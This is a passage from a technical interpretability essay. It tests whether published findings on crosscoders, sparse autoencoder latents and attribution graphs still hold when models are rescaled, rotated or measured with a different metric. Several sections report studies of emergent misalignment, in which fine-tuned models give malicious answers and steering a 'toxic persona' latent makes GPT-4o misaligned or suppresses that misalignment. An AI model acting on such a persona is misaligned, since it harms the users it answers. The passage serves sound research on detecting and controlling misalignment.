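Crosscoders avoid fitting a map. Lindsey and colleagues introduced them in 2024 to study what fine-tuning changes. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe a version that reads the activations of a base model and a chat model on the same text, computes a single code z, and reconstructs each model with its own dictionary:

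x̂_base = b_base + z_1 d_1^base + … + z_m d_m^base

x̂_chat = b_chat + z_1 d_1^chat + … + z_m d_m^chat

Each latent has one activation and two directions. If someone rotates the chat model, only the chat directions change. A latent that matters to only one model should have a column close to zero in the other, so researchers classify latents by relative decoder norm:

Δ_j = ½ (1 + (‖d_j^chat‖ − ‖d_j^base‖) / max(‖d_j^chat‖, ‖d_j^base‖))

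The score is 0.5 when a latent's two columns have equal length, and 0.95 when the column has length 2 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model. Minder and colleagues call latents chat-only if they score from 0.9 to 1, shared if they score from 0.4 to 0.6, and base-only if they score from 0 to 0.1.

Rescaling a latent doesn't change the value of this formula, because doubling z_j halves both columns and leaves their ratio the same, but the value does depend on the relative scale of the two models. If we multiply the chat model's residual stream by 3 and adjust its weights so that it still computes the same function, every chat column becomes three times as long. A latent with Δ = 0.5 then moves to 0.83 and no longer counts as shared. With a factor of 10, it would move to 0.95 and count as chat-only.

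Minder and colleagues found larger activations in the chat model, which shifted the whole distribution of relative norms towards the chat side. They interpret the shift as the chat model amplifying shared representations, but the relative norm alone cannot distinguish this from a change of scale that doesn't affect the outputs. Dividing each model's activations by their average length before training would remove the overall difference in scale and stop errors in the model with larger activations from counting for more in the loss.

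### False chat-only latents

Even with matched scales, a zero column does not prove that a feature is absent. The original crosscoder has an L1 penalty proportional to

z_j (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖),

summed over latents. Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which this penalty produces false chat-only latents.

In complete shrinkage, the sparsity penalty reduces a feature's decoder column to zero in one model even though the feature is present in both. The same effect makes activations too small in ordinary SAEs. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model whenever it is present, and the penalty weight λ is 1. If z_j is fixed at 1, the best chat column has length 1 − λ/2 = 0.5, and the best base column has length zero because 0.4 is less than λ/2. The relative norm is then 1, although the true lengths would give 0.8. The feature's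 contribution to the base activation becomes part of the reconstruction error.

The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared feature between latents. A shared latent with a column of length 1 in each model adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty when it fires with activation 1. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that always fire together can give the same reconstructions and also add 2. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, so a feature that exists in both models can appear as two model-specific ones.

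Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling to detect these cases. For each supposedly chat-only latent, they find the multiplier β that makes βz_j d_j^chat best fit the base model's activations, and divide it by the corresponding multiplier for the chat model. A ratio near 0 suggests that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that it is equally present in both models. They distinguish shrinkage from decoupling by applying the test separately to the base model's reconstruction error and to its reconstruction.

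The researchers trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. With the L1 penalty, 3,176 latents appeared to be chat-only, but most failed the test. They then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which doesn't shrink columns to zero and makes splitting a shared feature take two slots instead of one. Fewer latents in this crosscoder were chat-only by relative norm, but most of them passed the test.

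They also tested whether the latents mattered to behaviour by adding the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, running the result through the chat model's later layers, and measuring the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms, the top half reduced the divergence by 50 per cent near the start of responses, and the bottom half by 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead almost matched the BatchTopK result, so the L1 crosscoder contained useful latents that ranking by relative norm didn't identify.

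Latent scaling uses the chat direction d_j^chat to explain activations in the base model, which works here because the chat model inherited the base model's axes. If we replaced the base model with a rotated copy, most chat directions would explain almost nothing there, and shared latents would look chat-specific. The ratio also depends on scale, since tripling the chat activations divides it by 3. Because the crosscoder uses one code for both models, it cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that fires on different inputs after fine-tuning, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge.

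### Looking for small changes

BatchTopK has trouble when fine-tuning changes very little. A feature that affects a few kinds of text barely reduces the reconstruction error, so the limited slots go to common shared features. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that measures how well the crosscoder predicts the difference between the two models' activations:

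‖(x_ft − x_base) − (D_ft − D_base) z_Δ‖²

Here D_ft and D_base are the dictionaries for the fine-tuned and base models. The code z_Δ leaves out the 20 per cent of latents reserved for shared features, so only the other latents can explain the difference. The training data also include each model's responses to sampled prompts, which make the effects of fine-tuning easier to detect.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models fine-tuned to have a narrow behaviour, such as a false belief about baking or a tendency to give risky financial advice. The method found latents that controlled the behaviour in all ten models. An earlier method that also reserves shared latents succeeded in six, and plain BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded in at most five.

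Steering with some of these latents also changed the base model's output. When its activations were pushed along the baking latent, its answer to whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450 °F changed from a correct no to yes, so its later layers could already respond to that direction. A high relative norm in the fine-tuned model means that the crosscoder uses the direction mainly to reconstruct that model. It does not by itself show that fine-tuning created the feature.

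To check for false discoveries, Kassem and colleagues applied the method to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They measured relative norm as one column's length divided by the sum of both lengths, which is 0.5 for equal columns. All the non-shared latents fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce false differences between identical weights. A harder test would compare a model with a rotated or rescaled copy that computes the same function. The subtraction x_ft − x_base assumes that both models use the same axes and scale, so it would give a large difference even though the models behave identically.

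## Which published claims rest on properties that are not fixed?

The best-known findings about SAE features mostly hold under a change of parameters, because they come from interventions that alter a model's behaviour. Claims are weaker when they rank different latents by activation, depend on an unstated metric, or treat a latent from a single SAE as a unit of the model.

### Steering strength

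Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They steered the model by clamping latents, which means holding each at a fixed activation on every token. Clamping a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to 10 times its maximum activation made Sonnet identify itself as the bridge, and clamping one for code errors to 3 times its maximum made it report an error in correct code. They concluded that their descriptions of the latents match how the model uses them.

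This conclusion does not depend on the unit of activation. Rescaling a latent by c also multiplies its maximum by c, and its dictionary column shrinks to match:

(10 c z_max)(d / c) = 10 z_max d.

The clamped latent therefore contributes the same vector as before. If we rotate the model and the SAE together, the later layers turn the rotated vector into the same output, so the claim holds as stated in both cases.

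The multiples themselves are harder to interpret, because the same multiple can be a much larger intervention for one latent than for another. If one latent's contribution reaches a length of 40 and another's reaches 4, clamping both to 5 times their maximum produces contributions of length 200 and 20. Templeton and colleagues found that the useful strength varied between latents but was usually within 10 times the maximum in either direction, and that about 100 times the maximum produced nonsense.

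The maximum also depends on the reference text. The SAEs' training data contained no conversations in the format used for the steering experiments. In one experiment, Sonnet called itself a person when a latent related to AI assistants was held at −2 times its maximum. If that latent fires more strongly in conversations than in the reference text, the intervention was milder than −2 times its maximum in conversations would have been.

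*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) measures steering strength in a different unit, relative to the typical length of the layer's activations. The paper studies emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad data, such as insecure code or wrong health advice, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. It steers GPT-4o by adding a multiple of a latent's dictionary column at every token. If the typical activation has length 100 and the column has length 1, a strength of 0.4 adds a vector of length 40. For the two latents above, 40 is the maximum of the first and 10 times the maximum of the second. The strengths in the two papers therefore can't be compared without knowing each latent's maximum.

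Using a limit on behaviour to choose each latent's strength avoids the problem of units. For each latent, Wang and colleagues chose the highest strength that kept incoherence at or below 10 per cent, then measured misalignment. Halving a latent's column doubles the chosen strength and leaves the added vector unchanged, provided the search covers a wide enough range. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies the same limit to open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Its raw strengths differ between families because the dictionary columns differ in length.

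Templeton and colleagues also compared latents with steering vectors made from a few example texts. In five of seven cases, only the latent steered the model usefully, and in the other two, both methods worked. They tuned the strength of each vector by hand, so the choice of unit is unlikely to explain the result. But they chose the seven cases because steering with the latent worked, so the comparison favours the latents.

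### Shortlists by change in activation

Wang and colleagues had 2.1 million latents, too many to steer with each one, so they ranked them by how much their average activation on 44 evaluation prompts rose after fine-tuning, across nine misaligned models. They steered with the top 1,000 at a fixed strength of 0.4, kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment, tuned the strength for each, and ended with ten latents.

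The ranking compares different latents, so it depends on their units. The list of training settings gives no rule for the length of the dictionary columns and refers to Gao and colleagues' paper on TopK SAEs for details. If the columns have length 1, the ranking measures the increase in average contribution length. Without a rule that fixes the columns' length, the ranking has no definite meaning. The fixed strength of 0.4 has the same problem, because it adds a longer vector when a latent's column is longer.

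The steering results still support the main claim. One latent, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent, fires on speech by morally questionable characters. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. These effects do not depend on how the latent reached the shortlist. Its usual name, latent #10, is only its place in the ranking, which could change with the units.

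This latent's activation also rose when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Across the models in the main comparison, the change in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Both findings compare one latent with itself, so rescaling can't affect them.

Wang and colleagues also describe the ten latents as the ones that most strongly control misalignment, but their evidence covers only the 1,000 shortlisted latents, about 0.05 per cent of the dictionary. Latents outside the shortlist could have as much influence if a rise in activation does not reliably predict influence.

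Activation was a poor predictor of ablation effect in two prompts that Templeton and colleagues examined. One asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Latents for California and the Los Angeles Lakers had some of the largest ablation effects but ranked only 97th and 70th by activation. Across both prompts, activation correlated with ablation effect at 0.12, compared with about 0.81 for a gradient-based estimate. The arbitrary scale of z_j does not explain the low correlation, because the paper defines activation as z_j‖d_j‖, the length of the latent's contribution.

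Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, tested the change in activation more directly. They fine-tuned three language models on seven mixtures of question-answering data, in which between 0 and 100 per cent of the facts were new to the model. A higher share of new facts made the models worse at answering other questions. The researchers then looked for latents whose average activation rose or fell steadily as that share increased.

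Their two tests for a steady trend use only the order of the averages. Suppose a latent's seven averages are

0.10, 0.12, 0.11, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.25.

The Mann-Kendall test compares every pair of mixtures. Of the 21 pairs, 20 are in rising order and one is not, which gives a score of 19. The Spearman test ranks the averages, and the ranks have a correlation of 0.96 with the order of the mixtures. Multiplying all the averages by 100 changes neither result, so the trend criterion does not depend on scale.

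From the latents that passed both tests, Dimakopoulos and colleagues kept the 1,000 with the largest total change. They repeated this on 1,000 random resamples of the data and retained only the latents selected every time. When more than 1,000 latents pass the tests, the selection depends on the units used for each latent. They therefore first set every dictionary column to length 1 and moved its original length into the encoder, "to ensure fair comparison between features". The shortlist is well defined given this convention.

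Steering again provides the stronger evidence. In Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned only on new facts, steering with the best single latent raised accuracy from 17.8 to 23.8 per cent. A version fine-tuned only on facts the model had already learned scored 33.3 per cent. Control latents that showed no trend mostly had little effect or reduced accuracy. The improvement also held on test questions not used to choose the latents.

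Dimakopoulos and colleagues compared their shortlist with one that simply ranked latents by the difference in average activation between the two extreme mixtures. The two overlapped by only 18 to 41 per cent. Most of the latents that ranked high on the simple difference but failed their selection did not improve accuracy, and the simple shortlist omitted five of their twelve best latents. Their task was different from emergent misalignment, but the results suggest that a shortlist based on increases in activation can miss influential latents. Steering GPT-4o with a random sample of latents from outside the 1,000 would show how serious the problem is for emergent misalignment.

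Another SAE might not contain the toxic persona latent. It might split toxic speech between several latents or combine it with sarcasm, which several of the other finalists represent. The latent responds to several kinds of bad data across the nine misaligned models, but Wang and colleagues analysed all nine with the same SAE. The claim that this direction controls misalignment would hold even if another SAE lacked the latent, but showing that GPT-4o represents a toxic persona as a single unit requires evidence from SAEs trained with other seeds.

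### Neighbourhoods and lobes

Templeton and colleagues examined groups of latents whose directions have high cosines with one another. They found latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio near the Golden Gate Bridge latent, latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite further away, and latents for tourist attractions in other regions further still. They concluded that the distance between directions corresponds roughly to how related the concepts are.

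The SAEs read the residual stream, so with a standard normalizer every equivalent copy of the model would give the same cosines. The claim still assumes the ordinary metric, both in measuring the angles and in training the SAEs. The paper supports it with a few neighbourhoods and invites readers to browse others, but readers can't tell from examples how often close latents are unrelated. Zhang and Wang later found a moderate correlation between cosine and similarity of description, which supports a claim that holds "roughly" but not a much stronger one.

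A related claim in the same paper depends on the coordinates in which the residual stream is stored. Templeton and colleagues checked whether their latents merely copied single neurons or single residual coordinates. For 82 per cent of the latents in the smallest SAE, no neuron in an earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. Rotating the residual stream doesn't affect this result, because it leaves the neurons unchanged. Templeton and colleagues also found no strong correlation with any residual coordinate, but a rotation could change that. If we rotated the model so that the Golden Gate Bridge direction became the first coordinate axis, that coordinate would correlate strongly with the Golden Gate Bridge latent. The residual-coordinate result therefore applies to the axes that training produced and needn't hold for every model that computes the same function.

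Dimakopoulos and colleagues likewise interpret an angle without comparing it to a baseline. They describe cosines of about 0.3 between their best latents as low, and infer that these latents spread over a subspace instead of clustering. Rotation wouldn't change the cosines, but 0.3 is far higher than the typical cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions.

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) compares angles and firing patterns across a whole dictionary. It groups about 16,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B into "lobes" by how often they fire in the same block of 256 tokens. One lobe contains latents for mathematics and code. Latents in the same lobe also tend to have similar directions.

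A latent counted as firing only if its activation was above 1. This cutoff depends on the units, so rescaling a latent can change how often it appears to fire with others. The lobes are therefore reproducible only with the published SAE's scaling or with a cutoff of zero.

The evidence that a latent's direction is related to its lobe is more robust. Li and colleagues compared the lobes with clusters based on cosines, and they also trained a linear classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its direction. A linear classifier can make the same predictions after any invertible change of basis if its weights change to match, so the classifier result does not depend on angles. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above chance in the first test and 74 in the second. These figures show that a relationship exists, but they do not measure its strength.

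Li and colleagues also report that the directions spread unequally across dimensions, with variances that follow a power law steepest in the middle layers. Rotating the directions preserves this pattern, but whitening them would remove it, so the claim holds for the ordinary metric but not for every reasonable metric.

### Parallelograms

In the classic parallelogram of concepts, "woman" minus "man" roughly equals "queen" minus "king". Li and colleagues looked for such parallelograms, which they call crystals, among the differences between SAE directions in Gemma-2-2B, and found "mostly noise". They then examined the first-layer activation vectors of single words and found that irrelevant properties such as word length distorted the parallelograms. When they projected these properties out, the parallelograms became much clearer.

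Suppose one coordinate distinguishes capitals from countries and another counts letters:

| Word | Capital | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 0 | 7 |
| Vienna | 1 | 6 |
| Switzerland | 0 | 11 |
| Bern | 1 | 4 |

The difference between Vienna and Austria is (1, −1), and the difference between Bern and Switzerland is (1, −7). The cosine between these differences is 0.8. If we drop the second coordinate, the two differences are identical.

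An exact parallelogram is exact under every metric, because if b − a = d − c, then A(b − a) = A(d − c) for every matrix A. But the metric does affect how close an imperfect parallelogram is to an exact one, and projecting out a direction amounts to choosing a metric in which that direction has no length. This can be sensible if the direction is unrelated to meaning, but Li and colleagues note that some of the directions they removed had no clear interpretation.

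The improvement is less surprising given that it came from linear discriminant analysis. This method takes word pairs labelled by relation, such as country and capital, and finds directions along which pairs with the same label agree and pairs with different labels differ. That is close to optimizing for clearer parallelograms. With fewer examples than dimensions, the method can produce tight clusters even from meaningless labels. A convincing test would choose the directions using some word pairs and measure the parallelograms on others.

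Even a successful test of that kind would concern the model's activations. The claim that SAE directions form parallelograms would still need new evidence, because the direct search for them mostly failed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) suggests another possible reason for the failure. It reports that SAEs represent curved structures by covering them with many narrow, partly redundant latents, which makes the geometry hard to see in single directions. If so, relations between concepts might be easier to find between groups of latents. Some neighbouring latents might also represent adjacent pieces of one curve instead of separate concepts.

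### Angles that affect training

Some claims use angles to explain how a model learns. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews explanations of emergent misalignment, including one in which training on one feature spills over to others that lie close to it. The ordinary metric has a better justification here. Suppose a step of gradient descent adds ηd_i to one row of a weight matrix, where η is a small number. That row's response to d_j then changes by

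η(d_i·d_j),

so features with similar directions do affect each other.

At a site that allows stretching, however, an equivalent copy of the model has the directions Ad_i and Ad_j, and the same kind of step changes the response by η d_iᵀAᵀA d_j. Two models can therefore give identical outputs now but learn differently from the same new data. Evidence for the spillover account has to be measured in the coordinates in which the model was trained, and it has to allow for the optimizer, since Adam does not take plain gradient steps.

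### Edges in attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces how a model arrives at its next token on one prompt. To build such graphs, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced a model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. This resembles an SAE, but each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the outputs of the MLP blocks from that layer onwards. The graph's nodes are the active latents, the input tokens, the reconstruction errors and the output scores. The edge from latent s to latent t is

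E(s, t) = a_s w(s, t),

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s, t) is how much each unit of it adds to the pre-activation of t. For this calculation, they hold the attention weights and the normalizers' denominators fixed. The edges into t then add up to its pre-activation.

Rescaling the source feature s by c multiplies its activation a_s by c and divides w(s, t) by c, so the edge stays the same. Rescaling the target feature t by c multiplies every edge into t by c. Changing the activation basis does not affect the edges, because w(s, t) pairs decoder columns with encoder rows.

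Suppose latent t receives edges of 6 and 3, and latent u receives an edge of 4. If we rescale u by 10, its edge becomes 40, the largest in the graph, but the first edge into t is still twice the second. Edges therefore share a unit when they enter the same node, but not when they enter different latents.

Dividing each edge by the total into its target solves this. The total into t is 9, so the first source supplies two-thirds of it. If t in turn adds 3 to the score of an output token, that source adds 2 to the score by way of t:

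(6 / 9) × 3 = 2.

If we rescale t by 10, the result is (60 / 90) × 3, which is also 2. Edges can be negative. Edges of 30 and −21 also add up to 9, and dividing by that sum gives shares of 333 and −233 per cent. Dividing by the sum of their absolute values gives 59 and 41 per cent. Both methods remove the unit, but they can rank edges differently, so a paper has to state which one it uses.

This matters most when researchers prune a graph to its most important parts. Ameisen and colleagues do this by keeping the nodes and edges with the most direct or indirect influence on the output. One of their graphs shows how a model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N. Three main paths lead from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the output "DAG". The claim that these paths matter most is independent of the latents' units only if the pruning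 normalizes the edges at each node.

A search for connections that hold across many prompts uses the weight w(s, t) without the activation, and this weight depends on the units of both latents. Ranking such weights by size therefore has no definite meaning unless they are normalized. Ameisen and colleagues also found them hard to interpret because of interference between latents, which normalizing would not remove.

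A correctly normalized graph may still not match the model's own computation. The replacement model for a single prompt reproduces the original output exactly only because it adds the reconstruction errors back. Without them, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the model in about half of the test cases. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that equal outputs do not guarantee equal mechanisms, so they perturbed latents in the original model. The effects generally agreed qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations. This is good evidence for the links they tested, but the other links depend on one trained transcoder, and training with another seed might give different nodes.

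### Sorting the claims

| Claim | What could change it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with a latent changes behaviour as its description suggests (Templeton and colleagues, Wang and colleagues) | No reparameterization | Survives as stated |
| The toxic persona latent rises more in misaligned models (Wang and colleagues) | No reparameterization | Survives as stated |
| A latent's activation follows the share of new facts (Dimakopoulos and colleagues) | No reparameterization | Survives as stated |
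| One edge into a node is twice another (Ameisen and colleagues) | No reparameterization | Survives as stated |
| A latent needs 10 times its maximum (Templeton and colleagues) | Other reference text | Survives with the convention named |
| Latents with similar directions have related meanings (Templeton and colleagues) | Another metric | Survives with the convention named |
| Latents form lobes (Li and colleagues) | Rescaling, because of the firing cutoff | Survives with the convention named |
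| A shortlist contains the largest changes in activation (Dimakopoulos and colleagues) | Rescaling | Survives with the convention named |
| One edge is the largest in the graph | Rescaling its target | Survives with the convention named |
| Ten latents control misalignment most strongly (Wang and colleagues) | Rescaling before the shortlist, or a new seed | Needs new evidence |
| A toxic persona is a single unit of GPT-4o | A new seed | Needs new evidence |
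| SAE directions form parallelograms (Li and colleagues) | Another metric, or a new seed | Needs new evidence |
| The untested links in a graph are the model's own steps | A new transcoder | Needs new evidence |

Counts of chat-only crosscoder latents and lists of residual coordinates need a stated convention. The claim that SAE latents are a model's canonical units needs new evidence.

### The cheapest check for each type of claim

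A claim that compares the activations of different latents can be tested without any training by rescaling each latent, along with any threshold, by its own random factor, for example between 0.1 and 10, and running the analysis again. In a TopK SAE, the selection of active latents must stay as it was before the rescaling. Any shortlist, cutoff or ranking of edges that changes depends on the units. The paper can then either state its convention or replace the quantity, for example by using contribution length instead of activation.

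Rotating the model and the SAE together tests claims that mention coordinates or use preprocessing that treats each coordinate separately. This test also requires no training. The outputs and latent activations should stay the same apart from small rounding errors, which confirms that the rotation was done correctly. The rotation would change Templeton and colleagues' comparison between latents and residual coordinates, but not their comparison with neurons. Multiplying the residual stream by a constant such as 3 at the same time also shows which claims depend on absolute lengths.

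Claims about angles need a test with another metric. The quickest test is to keep the existing dictionary and recompute the cosines after whitening the activations. If the neighbourhoods change substantially, the claim depends on the metric. If they don't, a stronger test is to retrain the SAE on stretched activations, map its dictionary back with A⁻¹ and look for the same neighbourhoods. The stretch should be moderate, since with an extreme one the SAE fails to capture most of the space. The comparison also needs a second SAE trained on the original activations with a new seed, because some neighbourhoods will differ between runs anyway.

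The way to test a claim about a single latent is to retrain the SAE with new seeds and repeat the whole search. For the toxic persona latent, the test is whether the same procedure again finds a latent with similar top-activating passages and a similar steering effect. Looking only for a similar direction would take less work but be less informative. Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on 136 billion tokens, so repeating their study would take a lot of compute. Retraining a smaller SAE on an open model with emergent misalignment would test whether such latents reappear in general, but not whether this one would reappear in GPT-4o.

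The new runs also have to start from independent weights. Gupte and colleagues adapted their SAE to each new model with three seeds, but all three runs started from the same trained SAE, so agreement between them would show only that the adaptation is repeatable.
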